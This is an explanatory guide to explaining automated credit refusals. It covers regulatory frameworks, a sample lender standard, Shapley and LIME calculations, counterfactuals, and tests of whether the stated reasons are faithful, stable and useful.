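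Suppose the hypothetical lender replaces its regression with a neural network for the same loans. The network gets a higher rating because nobody can interpret it, so the lender must do more to explain a model that is harder to explain. This is partly reasonable, since the regression meets most demands without extra work. But the applicant needs the same things from her letter whichever model the lender uses. The ratings also give developers a reason to describe their models as simpler than they are. It seems better to base what an explanation must achieve on the use and the recipient, and to base the amount of testing needed to show that it does so on the model's complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest asking developers to justify a complex model by showing how far it outperforms simpler ones under varied conditions.

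### Three designs to borrow from

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020) defines four levels of explanation, graded by depth. It is a non-binding discussion document published by the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers.

| Level | Question it answers | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What is the algorithm for, and how does it work in outline? | Observing its outputs, or an information sheet |
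| 2. Justification | Why did it produce this result? | Simplified reasons, possibly with a counterfactual |
| 3. Approximation | How does it work, as far as one can infer? | Explanation methods applied to the model, and an analysis of its structure |
| 4. Replication | How can one prove that it works correctly? | A line-by-line review of the code, all the data, and the model's parameters |

Levels apply to explanations rather than models. A decision tree can have a level 4 explanation that sets out every branch, or a level 1 explanation stating only that it is a tree and which inputs it uses. Dupont and colleagues choose the level by recipient and risk. In one of their examples, the team validating a model that calculates a bank's solvency margin needs level 4, while the directors who approve the model need only level 2. In another, a customer who receives an automatically prefilled insurance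 quote needs level 2 and internal control needs level 3.

Their examples do not include a refused loan. The insurance quote is the nearest match, because it carries the same risks of misinformation and discrimination, and it suggests level 2 for the applicant. However, Telecom Paris, a French engineering school, lists level 1 as sufficient for consumers in its summary of the scheme. Under that reading, a lender would only have to tell the applicant that a statistical model had assessed her credit history.

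The levels also measure an explanation's depth, not its truth. A letter that lists missed payments as the reason when the 45% rule stopped the loan still answers the question "why this result?", so it looks like a level 2 explanation. Dupont and colleagues treat accuracy separately, as one of seven properties of an ideal explanation, and accept that no explanation will have all seven. They call the scale an oversimplification meant to help people choose a target. It works well for that, and for showing an organisation that its validators and customers need different documents.

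The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sorted explanations by content instead. The guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute (2020), the national institute for AI, aims to help organisations explain AI decisions to the people they affect. It is not a statutory code. It has six types of explanation:

- rationale, the reasons for the decision;
- responsibility, who runs the system and whom to ask for a human review;
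- data, what information went into the decision and how the organisation used it;
- fairness, what the organisation did to avoid bias;
- safety and performance, how accurate and reliable the system is;
- impact, how the decision may affect the person and society.

Each type of explanation can cover the organisation's general process or the outcome in one case. The organisation chooses which types to prioritise based on the sector, the effect on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience.

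For credit decisions, the most useful feature of the guidance is that it separates rationale explanations from data explanations. A data explanation would list two missed payments and the bureau that reported them, so the applicant could spot a missed payment that belonged to somebody else. But a lender can cover all six types of explanation badly. The guidance helps lenders choose topics and write about them, but doesn't specify what result would make an explanation of any type fail.

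The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) creates no new requirements and builds its advice around particular uses. It recommends that supervisors require insurers to explain outcomes meaningfully, by giving "understandable, transparent and relevant insights" into how the system decides. Consumers should get plain language, and auditors and supervisors should get technical detail, such as how the insurer collected its data and why it chose its methods.

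Unusually, the IAIS also drafted sentences that an insurer might send. In the underwriting example, driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The remaining 10% is unexplained, and the customer can't tell whether her location raised or lowered the premium. In the claims example, the timing and nature of an incident "matched patterns requiring additional verification", which gives the claimant nothing to check. In a third example, a chatbot reports 85% confidence in its answer. That figure may help a customer decide whether to ask for a person, but it doesn't explain the answer.

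The samples are still valuable because a reader can find these faults in them, while the phrase "relevant insights" is too vague to fault in this way. A lender can write its own sample, the worst letter it would accept, before it approves any system. It can follow the ACPR in matching the depth of an explanation to its recipient and the ICO in separating reasons from data, but it will have to write the pass mark itself.

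### A sample standard for credit refusals

The following standard is for the hypothetical US lender with the 20% threshold and the 45% rule. Some of its requirements go beyond US law. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Recipient and purpose | A refused applicant without technical knowledge, who must be able to check the facts the lender used, dispute wrong ones and see what stopped the loan |
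| Required content | Every policy rule that would have stopped the loan by itself. If the estimate was above 20%, the factors that contributed most to it, normally no more than four. Any other reason an employee relied on. For each reason, the value used and its source. How to dispute a value. No general phrases such as "credit policy" |
| Accuracy test | Before each letter goes out, software compares it with the stored data and the record of rules applied. Each quarter, a reviewer who did not build the model recalculates the main factors for a random sample of letters, using the approved method and reference group (the people with whom the method compares each applicant). A letter fails if it names a factor that did not count against the applicant, or omits one that counted more than a factor it names |
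| Numerical limits | Rules and values: no mismatches; the lender holds any letter that has one. Main factors: at most one failed letter in a sample of 473. Usefulness: at least 85 of 100 test readers notice a false entry planted in a letter |
| Evidence kept for five years | Inputs and their sources, model version, threshold, rules applied, calculated contributions, any change by an employee, the letter as sent, all test results |
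| Events that trigger re-approval | A new or retrained model; a change to the threshold, a policy rule, a data source, the method for finding reasons, the reference group or the wording; a missed limit; a ruling against the lender; a change in the law; otherwise, 12 months since the last approval |
| Approved by | Name, role and date |

The software would reject the letter in the earlier example because it left out the 45% rule. A letter that meets the standard would state that her repayments take 50% of her income and that the lender's limit is 45%. Because her estimate was 25%, it would also list her two missed payments and her use of 85% of her credit limit, and name the bureau that supplied those figures.

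With a sample of 473 letters and one failure allowed, a system that names the wrong factors in 1% or more of its letters would pass less than one time in twenty. If the error rate is exactly 1%, the chance of finding no failures in a random sample of *n* letters is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of finding exactly one is *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. For *n* = 473, these add up to just under 5%. A lender could get the same assurance from 299 letters with no failures allowed, but that test would reject more good systems. A system that gets one letter in a thousand wrong passes the 299-letter test about 74% of the time and the 473-letter test about 92% of the time.

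Repeated testing weakens this protection. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The lender should therefore find and fix the cause of a failure before drawing a new sample, and keep the failed results on file.

The 1% figure is a choice. If the lender refuses 12,000 people a year, a 1% error rate means 120 wrong letters. Regulation B allows no such error rate, because it entitles each applicant to accurate reasons. It does excuse an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it, but the lender must correct the error once it is discovered. The test records could help prove that such procedures existed, but they would not excuse a method that picks the wrong factors by design. The standard's 1% limit only decides whether the lender may keep using the system, and the lender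 must still correct every wrong letter it finds.

Some evidence supports the target of 85 readers. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, 92% of participants challenged a refusal based on false data, so a clear letter should be able to reach 85%. How to run that trial and establish which factors really contributed most are questions about testing.

Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep its records of a consumer application for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The sample standard uses five years because an applicant has that long to sue under ECOA. Keeping the model version matters as much as keeping the letter. Dupont and colleagues point out that a retrained model may give a different result for the same inputs, and they recommend archiving every version a firm has used.

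Most of the triggers for re-approval come from E-23, under which new models, modifications, breaches of performance limits, significant data changes and scheduled dates prompt a review. The lender in the example has to add changes to its threshold, policy rules and letter wording, because any of these can make the reasons wrong even when the model stays the same.

### Fixed limits and judgment

A fixed limit prevents people from adjusting the standard to fit the result. If the lender sets the limit at one failure in 473 before the test and the reviewer finds six, nobody can decide afterwards that six was acceptable. An auditor can repeat the count, and the lender can compare this year's result with last year's. Without a limit, the answer tends to be the "yes, to a certain extent" that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe, and a product team under pressure will treat that as sufficient.

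The Global Federation of Insurance Associations warned in *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be 'balanced and proportionate'* (2025), its response to the draft of the IAIS paper, that overly prescriptive guidance could quickly become obsolete. That is a good reason for a regulator not to write 473 letters into law for every lender, but a much weaker reason for a lender to leave the number out of its own standard, which it can revise within weeks. The Canadian forum's report describes a problem that applies to internal standards too. When governance becomes routine, people concentrate on completing every item and lose sight of the risk.

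A rule can sound strict and still depend on judgment. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a model bought from another company as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model on the best information available. Until someone defines a test for full understanding, the Emirati rule depends on judgment as much as the Japanese one does, because two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a firm "fully" understands a neural network.

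In the sample standard, software can check whether a letter names the right rule and repeats the right figures, so the limit for those errors can be zero. The lender has to use judgment to decide whether "missed payments" is specific enough for an applicant to act on, and to choose the 1% figure. It should make both decisions and record its reasons when it writes the standard, before anyone knows whether the system will pass. If it later wants to use a system that has failed, it should record that decision as an exception and leave the limit unchanged.

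Someone also has to read the letters that fail. An error rate under 1% can hide a serious fault if the errors all affect one group, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories. With 12,000 refusals a year, a fault that made the letters to 60 such applicants wrong would add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The system would probably still pass, so a reviewer would have to notice what the failed letters had in common.

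## Producing the reasons for one decision

A lender that must name the factors that contributed most to a refusal needs a way to calculate each factor's contribution. It must also choose whom to compare the applicant with, and that choice can change the main reason for the refusal even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors and approves anyone who reaches 560 points:

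score = 600 + 2 × (income in thousands of dollars) − 3 × (debt ratio) + 4 × (years of credit history).

The debt ratio is the percentage of income spent on debt repayments. An applicant earns $30,000, has a debt ratio of 45% and has had credit for one year. Her score is 600 + 60 − 135 + 4 = 529, so she is 31 points short and the lender refuses her.

The lender has to compare her with somebody before it can say that a factor counted against her, because the formula alone doesn't give the reasons. Her income added 60 points, for example, but a typical applicant's income might add 90.

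### Dividing up the gap

The average applicant to this lender earns $45,000, has a debt ratio of 30% and eight years of credit history, and scores 632. The refused applicant scored 103 points lower, and the lender needs to divide that difference among the three factors.

SHAP, a popular method from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is based on Shapley values from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of the profit they add to each possible group of colleagues.

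In a credit score, the factors take the place of the employees. The lender starts with the reference group's values and switches to the applicant's values one factor at a time, noting how much each switch changes the score. The change can depend on which factors the lender has already switched, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

*φᵢ* = Σ [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

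- *φᵢ* is the contribution of factor *i*, and *n* is the number of factors, here three.
- *S* is a set of other factors that the lender has already switched, and *s* is the number of factors in it. The sum (Σ) covers every such set, including the empty one.
- *v*(*S*) is the average score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference group's values.
- The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when the lender switches factor *i* as well.
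- The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.)

For the debt ratio, the calculation has four parts.

| Already switched | Share of orders | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 632 | 587 | −45 |
| Income | 1/6 | 602 | 557 | −45 |
| Credit history | 1/6 | 604 | 559 | −45 |
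| Both | 1/3 | 574 | 529 | −45 |

The change is the same every time because this score is additive: each factor adds or subtracts its own points regardless of the others. The terms for income and history cancel out, leaving −3 × (45 − 30) = −45. The shares add up to 1, so the average is also −45. For any score that is a weighted sum, a factor's Shapley value is its weight times the applicant's value minus the group's average, or weight × (value − average). Income gives 2 × (30 − 45) = −30 and credit history gives 4 × (1 − 8) = −28, so the three factors together account for all 103 points.

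(Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the same rule for linear models, but prints the model's constant, 600 in this case, as the starting point for the sum. The contributions only add up to the applicant's score if one starts from the group's average score: 632 − 103 = 529.)

### Whom to compare her with

The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender choose reasons by picking the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. With an additive score, the shortfall in points on each factor equals its Shapley value, so a lender can follow the commentary using simple arithmetic.

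These rules still apply. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the reasons in a notice.

Suppose people who narrowly pass earn $35,000 on average, with a debt ratio of 45% and seven years of credit history. The two comparisons then give different results.

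| | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Points lost | Average just above the pass mark | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 45% | 30% | 45 | 45% | 0 |
| Income | $30,000 | $45,000 | 30 | $35,000 | 10 |
| Credit history | 1 year | 8 years | 28 | 7 years | 24 |
| Score | 529 | 632 | 103 | 563 | 34 |

Her main problem is debt if the lender compares her with all applicants, but it is her short credit history if the lender compares her with people who narrowly passed. Her debt ratio doesn't count against her in the second comparison because theirs is just as high. The lender could defend either answer under the commentary. With only three factors, a notice might list them all anyway, but if the model used fifty factors and the notice had room for four reasons, the two comparisons could produce notices with little in common.

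*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of this method developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. The method compares the refused applicant with any single approved profile. In the paper's example, the lender approves anyone with a chance of default of up to 25%, but the reference profile has a chance of only 1.6%.

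Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference much closer to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualified. That comparison also shows the applicant where she fell short of the actual requirement.

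That is a good argument, but reasons produced this way can leave an applicant unaware of an error that decided her case. If the lender had her debt ratio wrong and the true figure were 30%, she would score 574 and get the loan. The comparison with people who narrowly passed gives the debt ratio a contribution of zero, so the list of reasons would give her no cause to check it.

Comparing a refused applicant with people who narrowly passed also leaves a choice of which people to use. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 random people who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 from the same band whom the model's decision trees most often grouped with the applicant. Switching groups changed the main reason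 in 32% of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults changed it in only about 7%.

In one case Sudjianto and Burakov describe, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. Her late payments were the main reason for the refusal when she was compared with randomly chosen people, who were also using 53% on average. The more similar people all had late payments too but were using only 27% of their limits, so comparing her with them made her use of credit the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large, but the 32% covers all the refusals they examined. A lender's written standard should therefore specify how to draw the reference group, including the width of the band, before anyone sees which reasons it produces.

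### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual needs no reference group. The applicant is 31 points short, so the lender divides 31 by the weight of each factor. Any one of these changes would have brought her to 560 if nothing else changed:

- a debt ratio 10.3 points lower, at 34.7%;
- an income $15,500 higher, at $45,500;
- 7.75 more years of credit history.

The debt ratio is the most practical one to change, because few people can raise their income by half and nobody can make a credit history age faster. She spends $13,500 a year on repayments and would need to reduce that to $10,400, a cut of about $260 a month. She might manage it by paying off a small loan or refinancing a larger one.

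However, she may be able to correct an error in a factor that she can't change. If the credit bureau had left out an account she opened nine years ago, adding it would take her score to 561. A lender is not allowed to omit a principal reason merely because she can do nothing about it.

The $15,500 income figure is misleading because it assumes that her debt ratio stays at 45%, which would require her repayments to grow with her income. If her repayments stayed at $13,500, earning more would also lower her debt ratio, and a rise of just over $5,300 would be enough. A lender that prints the single-factor answer would be telling her to find almost three times as much extra income as she needs.

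She could also change several things at once, and software can search for the combination closest to her present situation. *ReasonX* (2026) demonstrates a tool that lets users ask for the closest change that would reverse a decision. But "closest" depends on how one measures distance. If the lender treats $1,000 of income, one point of debt ratio and one year of history as equal steps, the shortest straight-line route to 560 is $2,100 more income, a debt ratio 3.2 points lower and 4.3 more years of history. If it instead counts each month of history as one step, the shortest route for the same applicant and score is $4,700 more income, a debt ratio 7.1 points lower and less than one month of extra history.

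Nair and colleagues suggest limiting the search to factors that applicants can change. They also warn that the lender estimates its model from data, so the exact boundary between approval and refusal is uncertain. Advice to aim for exactly 34.7% could therefore fail when the lender next updates its model.

### When factors interact

The rule of weight times distance works only if each factor's effect is independent of the others. Suppose the lender takes off another 40 points when an applicant has both a debt ratio above 40% and less than two years of credit history. The refused applicant meets both conditions, so her score drops to 489.

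The lender could compare her with a single profile that has the average values for all applicants. Changing the profile's debt ratio to hers first lowers the score by 45 points, without the 40-point penalty, because the profile still has eight years of history. Changing the history next lowers it by 68, which is 28 plus the penalty. In the reverse order, history lowers the score by 28 and the debt ratio by 85. The Shapley values are the averages, 65 for the debt ratio and 48 for history, so each includes half the penalty. History now ranks above income, which still accounts for 30.

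The counterfactuals change differently. Lowering her debt ratio to 34.7% or adding 7.75 years of history would still be enough, because either would also remove the penalty. But if her debt ratio stayed at 45%, she would now need $35,500 more income instead of $15,500.

Splitting a joint effect equally is a convention, and it can hide the factors that matter most to the applicant. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the estimated risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 units and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4 units, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit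 use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can omit factors that contributed to a refusal. Sometimes a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one does not remove the penalty, so neither would appear in the notice. Regulation B does not specify how to treat joint effects. A lender could calculate both rankings and have someone review the refusals where the two differ.

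Interactions can also produce reasons that make little sense to the applicant. In a case simulated by Sudjianto and Burakov, the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of her file counted against her in the comparison with randomly chosen people. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that a young file lowered the risk for people using much of their credit. Nair and colleagues would prevent such results by constraining the model so that a factor can only move the score in the direction credit experts expect.

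### When factors overlap

Credit models often contain several measures of nearly the same thing. In one of Nair and colleagues' simulated refusals, three of the four largest contributions came from overlapping measures of late payment, and the fourth came from the length of the credit history. A notice listing these four would have used three of its lines on one problem. When Nair and colleagues combined the overlapping measures, late payments accounted for 76% of the gap and credit history for 30%. (The total can exceed 100% because other factors worked in the applicant's favour.)

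Grouping also reduces the computation. An exact calculation against a single reference profile requires a score for every combination of switched and unswitched factors, or 8 scores for three factors and more than a million for twenty. But a group is less specific than a single factor. If income and the debt ratio form one group, the lender still has to work out which to name.

Overlap matters most when the lender chooses values for the factors it has not yet switched. *Marginal* Shapley values use the reference group's values for those factors, whatever the applicant's other values are. *Conditional* Shapley values use only values that tend to occur among people who share the applicant's already-switched values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but proposed the marginal calculation as a practical approximation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*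 (2026) points out that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be estimated.

For a refusal notice, the conditional version has a more serious drawback. Chen and colleagues explain that it spreads credit among correlated factors even if the model doesn't use all of them. Suppose the lender also records how long applicants have lived at their current address, and this always equals their years of credit history but is unrelated to the other factors. The scoring model doesn't use length of residence. Conditional Shapley values would still split the 28 points for credit history equally, giving 14 to length of residence. A notice that listed it would then break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the model scored. The marginal version gives an unused factor zero, so it is the safer choice here.

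### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is another common method. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

Applied to the raw figures in this example, LIME should roughly recover the score's own weights of 2, −3 and 4. These show how much one more unit of each factor would change the score, but not how many points the applicant lost compared with anyone else, which the lender needs for a notice. Nair and colleagues add that LIME will not work for refusals when the refused and approved profiles are far apart and a straight-line approximation fits poorly between them. According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, so its contributions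 may not add up to the model's output.

### Writing the notice

Before choosing reasons, the lender has to establish at which stage it refused the applicant. Under the CFPB's commentary, if she failed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If she passed it but an employee refused her, they must come from what the employee reviewed. If her score fell in a grey band between passing and failing and an employee decided, they must come from both. In this example, the lender refused her on her score alone.

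This wording fails:

> We could not approve your application because it did not meet the minimum score required by our credit policy.

It is true, but Regulation B rules out such general statements, and the applicant learns nothing that she could check or change. Ticking the nearest item on one of the regulation's sample forms would also fail if the lender actually used a different factor. (The CFPB's 2023 circular on these forms appears in its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the rule comes from the regulation's own appendix.)

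A defensible version, using the comparison with applicants who narrowly passed, could read:

> We refused your application mainly for these reasons:
>
> 1. Your credit history is one year long, according to your report from [credit bureau].
> 2. Your income is $30,000 a year, according to your application.
>
> These factors lowered your score the most compared with applicants who narrowly qualified.
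>
> We also considered your debt repayments, which take 45% of your income according to your application and credit report. If they had taken 34.6% or less, with no other changes, your score would have reached our minimum. Our requirements may change before you apply again.
>
> If any of these figures is wrong, please contact us at [address].

The two numbered factors meet the duty to give principal reasons, provided the lender's method is sound. The figures, their sources and the paragraph about debt go further than US law requires. That paragraph makes up for the weakness of the comparison by giving her the debt figure to check and the most practical change to make. A lender that used the average for all applicants would list the debt ratio first, then income and credit history.

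The letter must also include the standard statements required by the two federal credit laws, which the model notices in Regulation B combine. The Federal Reserve Board revised those notices in 2011 to cover lenders' use of credit scores. If this lender had relied on a bureau's credit score, it would have to disclose that score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. It would still have to give its own reasons for the decision, because those factors explain the bureau's score.

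A language model can draft the text from the calculated contributions. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP values for a record in a German credit dataset. The letter gave the 48-month loan term as the main reason and compared it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. A check found that every value, direction and ranking in the letter matched the SHAP results. Such a check catches drafting errors, but if the lender had calculated the SHAP values against an unsuitable comparison group, the letter would pass but give the applicant the wrong main reason.

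## Testing whether the reasons are true, stable and useful

A refusal letter can match the calculated contributions exactly and still mislead the applicant if the calculation was unsound. Nobody can look up the true reasons behind a neural network's estimate, so the lender must test the stated reasons indirectly. The lender can recompute them, change the factors they name, make small changes to the inputs, compare explanation methods, and ask people to use the letter.

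### Recomputing the reasons

The reviewer first recalculates the reasons from the stored inputs, model version and reference group. Compared with people who narrowly passed, the applicant in the previous section lost 24 points on credit history and 10 on income. If her letter lists income first, something went wrong between the calculation and the letter. The reviewer should use separately written code, because running the lender's program again would repeat any bug in it.

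Many explanation tools estimate contributions from a random sample of altered records, so two runs on the same file can rank factors with similar contributions in a different order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this as genuine instability, because the method and all its settings stayed the same. Storing the random seed lets a reviewer reproduce the result but doesn't make it more reliable. The lender should increase the sample size until the ranking stops changing.

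Recomputing can't show that the inputs were true or that the method picks the right reasons. If the credit bureau put somebody else's missed payment on the applicant's file, the second calculation will include it too.

### Changing the factors the letter names

If missed payments really raised an applicant's estimated risk, removing them should lower it. This test of faithfulness has several versions, including two that Shanklin and colleagues describe and that researchers first used on text. The *comprehensiveness* test removes the named factors and measures how far the output moves. The *sufficiency* test keeps only those factors and measures how much of the original output remains.

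The two can favour opposite explanations. Suppose a typical approved applicant scores 600 and the pass mark is 560. The model deducts 60 points if someone has a late payment, a debt in collection or both, and 20 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems scores 520. In credit, "removing" a factor means resetting it to the typical applicant's value.

| Reason named | Score if the lender resets only this | Score if the lender resets everything else |
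|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 520 | 540 |
| Short credit history | 540 | 580 |
| Late payment and debt in collection | 580 | 540 |

The short history scores higher than the late payment on comprehensiveness, because resetting the late payment changes nothing while the debt in collection remains. The late payment scores higher on sufficiency, because it is enough for a refusal by itself. Naming the late payment and the debt together scores well on both tests, so the lender should test the reasons in a letter as a set as well as one by one.

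Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard measures can reverse each other's rankings in this way. They conclude that each measure checks a different claim, and that a list of factors doesn't specify which claim it makes. The lender has to decide that first. It should also avoid a circular test. Shanklin and colleagues construct a measure that, for letters of a fixed length, always scores the factors with the largest Shapley contributions highest, so a lender that selects its reasons by Shapley value would always pass.

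The altered records also have to be possible. Sudjianto and Burakov change an applicant's card balance, credit limit and percentage of credit in use together, because the percentage is the balance divided by the limit. Changing only one of them would produce a record that no real applicant could have.

Advice about what to change needs its own test, because a factor's contribution may not show what would happen if the applicant changed it. Suppose a model adds 10 points for each account up to five and deducts 10 for each one after that. An applicant with nine accounts gets 10 points, the same as a reference applicant with one, so the Shapley contribution of her number of accounts is zero. Yet closing one account would raise her score by 10 points.

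Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a similar method that follows the model's slope from a reference point to the case being explained. If the model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, neither method is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to a small change in the input.

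They also tested this on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, picked 20 examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the explanations predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models.

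A letter can still state which factors separate an applicant from a reference group, but these results rule out treating that list as advice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, which can take many queries for a broad question. In their example, detecting sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 queries. The lender needs only one query to check the much narrower claim in the previous section's letter, that a debt ratio of 34.6% would have been low enough.

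### Making small changes to the inputs

Two people with almost identical files should normally receive similar reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near each record *x* for the altered record *x′* that changes the explanation *E* most for its distance from the original:

*L*(*x*) = max ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x′*)‖ / ‖*x* − *x′*‖

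A high value means that a slight change in the input can produce a very different explanation. No single value is right for every use, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the measure to compare methods. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear model, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In an image test of another method, a classifier recognised the same breed of dog in two nearly indistinguishable pictures, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the explanations were markedly different.

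A lender can run the same kind of test by adding $100 to an applicant's income. In the additive score, this changes income's contribution by 0.2 points, so it can reorder the reasons only if two of them were nearly tied. But some models have real jumps. In the earlier variant with a 40-point penalty for a debt ratio above 40% and a short history, an applicant with a short history incurs the penalty at 40.1% but not at 39.9%, so the reasons should differ. The reviewer therefore needs to record the score alongside the reasons. If the reasons change while the score barely moves, the explanation method is more likely to be at fault than the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that explanations which vary arbitrarily across similar cases are worse than none. That criticism is fair when the score barely moves, but not when the model has a real jump.

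Retraining the model is a much larger disturbance. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when factors are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect a single model, survive retraining and put every factor in order. Rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging the contributions over at least 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%, but requires declaring some factors tied.

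The results concern a factor's importance across all cases, so the 68% is not an error rate for refusal letters. Averaging explanations over 25 models is also a poor fit for these letters. An applicant is entitled to the reasons for her own refusal, and 24 of the models played no part in it unless the lender scores applicants with all 25.

### Comparing methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

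Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One covered criminal defendants and had seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings in several cases, so features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On images, however, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

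The 2026 replies question what this disagreement proves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that many of the methods calculate different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. *GRANITE* traces the disagreement to how a method fills in missing factors and how it treats interactions between factors, and looks for groups of cases in which these two choices don't matter.

The simple credit score supports the replies. LIME would put credit history first because it has the largest weight, while Shapley values calculated against the average applicant put the debt ratio first. Both are correct, but only the second gives the kind of reason a refusal letter must include. Comparing methods is informative when both use the same output, factors and reference group, because a difference then points to a programming error or too small a sample. Agreement is weaker evidence than it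 seems, since both methods can miss the same problem.

A reviewer can also compare models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three factors differed, and in 8.0% all three did. Each explanation may describe its own model correctly. A lender that chooses between two equally accurate models is therefore also choosing what it will tell the people it refuses.

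### When the lender has something to hide

All of these tests are easier to trust when the people running them want to find faults. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest developer could hide discrimination from these methods. Both query the model with altered records, which often look unlike any real person's. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish real records from altered ones. Their model discriminated when the detector classified a record as real, and used a harmless decoy factor when it classified the record as altered.

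The underlying models based their decisions only on race in two crime datasets and only on sex in the German credit dataset. The table shows the share of test cases in which a single decoy replaced race or sex as the top factor.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to deceive. With two decoys, the success rate on the crime datasets fell to 67% and 71%. The models built to deceive SHAP also reproduced only 75% to 91% of the original discriminatory decisions, while those built for LIME reproduced all of them. A reviewer can avoid this deception by comparing the decisions on real men and women with similar files, because the detector then has no altered records to recognise.

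*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a bank can manipulate its explanations without a hidden detector. When developers debug their own model, everyone involved wants an accurate explanation. But a bank that refuses a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give her one she can't contest. A complex model has no single true reason for a result, so the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model.

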